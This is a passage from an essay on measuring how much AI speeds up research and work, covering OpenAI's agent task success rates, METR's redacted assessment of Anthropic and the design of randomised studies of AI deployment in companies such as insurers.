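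These rates have a much clearer denominator than the 95 per cent figure. It includes only the tasks of a given length that researchers handed to an agent, so 46 per cent isn't the share of research that AI can do. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46 per cent of that, agents would be doing 23 per cent of the total. Anthropic publishes a figure closer to a share of all research work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, measured by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, so this figure can't be ranked against OpenAI's.

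OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. That alone could produce a large rise in the success rate. Suppose agents never improve, and always complete 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 per cent. The agents available in October were in fact far better than those in March, and researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could have old and new agents attempt the same fixed set of tasks.

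A sound measurement also needs a way to decide whether an agent succeeded. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier for this and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out can greatly affect the success rate. For example, if 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeed and another 50 tasks are uncertain, the true rate for all 150 could be anywhere from 31 to 64 per cent. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form one series.

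The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November rates exclude such tasks, so an agent that saved a researcher seven hours after one short correction would not count as a success, but an agent that finished a useless analysis without help would.

A success rate can't show what the completed tasks were worth. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The logs don't record whether one task of the second kind was worth more or less than ten of the first. Measures of activity are even weaker evidence of value. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, but EconoTimes notes that a rise in this amount can reflect a switch to more expensive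 models. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues calculate in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, which doesn't mean that they got 13 times as much work done.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access. This comes closer to measuring value, although the question was hypothetical.

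Logs also don't show what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI estimated how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of working days on which a contributor's output would have taken at least 12 hours rose from 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch calls this suggestive but not causal evidence, because it had no comparison group of engineers working without AI.

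Combining usage logs with random assignment would fix much of the measurement problem. An AI company could give a new feature to randomly chosen customers a few months before the rest, then compare the two groups' results. Researchers have already done the hardest technical part. *How Organizations Use AI* links ChatGPT records to users' job roles and to public companies' finances, and one of its samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. It also shows that the public companies that adopted ChatGPT were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research, than those that didn't. Random assignment is necessary because these companies might have grown faster anyway.

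### Obstacles

Companies don't like outsiders to see how they work, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

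Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An insurer has fewer secrets that would help a rival, and researchers who study many insurers can publish totals that identify none of them. But a company could still withdraw its worst project from the study, so researchers should agree beforehand to report every withdrawal.

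AI tools also change during a study. An office that gets the claims system in September may get a better model than other offices got in January, and those offices' model will probably have changed by then too. A two-year study can measure the effect of having access to whatever the vendor currently offers, but not the effect of one model, because no company would keep the same model that long. The effect of access is closer to what a buyer wants to know. The researchers would need to record each change of model and report results separately by the half-year in which a project began.

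*Spillovers* occur when the tool affects people who don't have it. Suppose 20 handlers share a queue of 400 claims a day and settle 20 each. Ten of them get the tool, which is fastest on simple claims, so they take more of those and now settle 22 a day each. The other ten are left with more of the complicated claims and settle 18 each. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of four claims a day per handler, but the company still settles 400 in total. Randomising whole offices with separate queues avoids this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

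Handlers who are still waiting for the official system may be using ChatGPT on their phones. If their own chatbots help them settle two more claims a day than they would without AI, and the official system would help them settle three more, the experiment will find a difference of one. That result is useful to an insurer deciding whether to buy the system, but it understates AI's total effect on productivity, which an economist would want to know. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, calls such unofficial use a messy but helpful signal of where a company's procedures cause trouble. A ban would be hard to enforce, and METR's second trial suggests that many people would rather leave a study than go without AI. An anonymous questionnaire in every office could at least show how common unofficial use is.

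A study that recorded only profit would miss savings that competition passes on to customers and time that staff spend working more carefully. The insurer could therefore also record how many days customers wait for payment, how many appeal, and what they pay for their policies. The Danish researchers used official records to track pay and hours, and similar records could show whether workers share in the gains.

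### Who could run the study

A national statistical office is best placed to choose the sample because it has the business register, has experience handling confidential answers and doesn't sell AI. But it has difficulty getting companies to respond. If only one in ten agreed, as with the Census Bureau's longer set of AI questions, the office would have to approach about 890 companies to get 89, and those 89 might be unusually proud of their AI. Some official business surveys carry a legal duty to reply, which would help with the list of projects, but no government is likely to compel companies to select offices at random.

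University researchers could organise the lotteries with companies that volunteer. The full sample would give an unbiased success rate, and the smaller, keener group of volunteers would give a good estimate of benefits. The register would show how the volunteers differed from the rest. Following up 443 deployments at $20,000 each, an invented figure, would cost about $9 million, a tiny fraction of the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

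Existing proposals mostly concern companies that develop AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) argues that a third party should ideally survey staff and managers, with the same questions used across AI companies. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publish their progress towards AI that improves AI. That would make more figures public, but each company would still be measuring itself unless the law also required outside checks.

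METR has suggested several ways to fix its method. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, so that fewer people object to working without AI. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from holding any back but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none, which would also prevent withheld tasks but would make refusals more likely and require more people. In a later paper, METR (2026) still says that accurately comparing researchers with and without AI is very difficult.

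Comparing work with and without AI will get harder as fewer people remain willing to work without it, so companies could make the cleanest comparisons by starting now, in offices that don't yet have it. If a statistical agency enrolled projects throughout 2027 and followed each for two years, it would have final results at the end of 2029. It could publish interim success rates every six months, using survival analysis to avoid counting unfinished pilots as failures.
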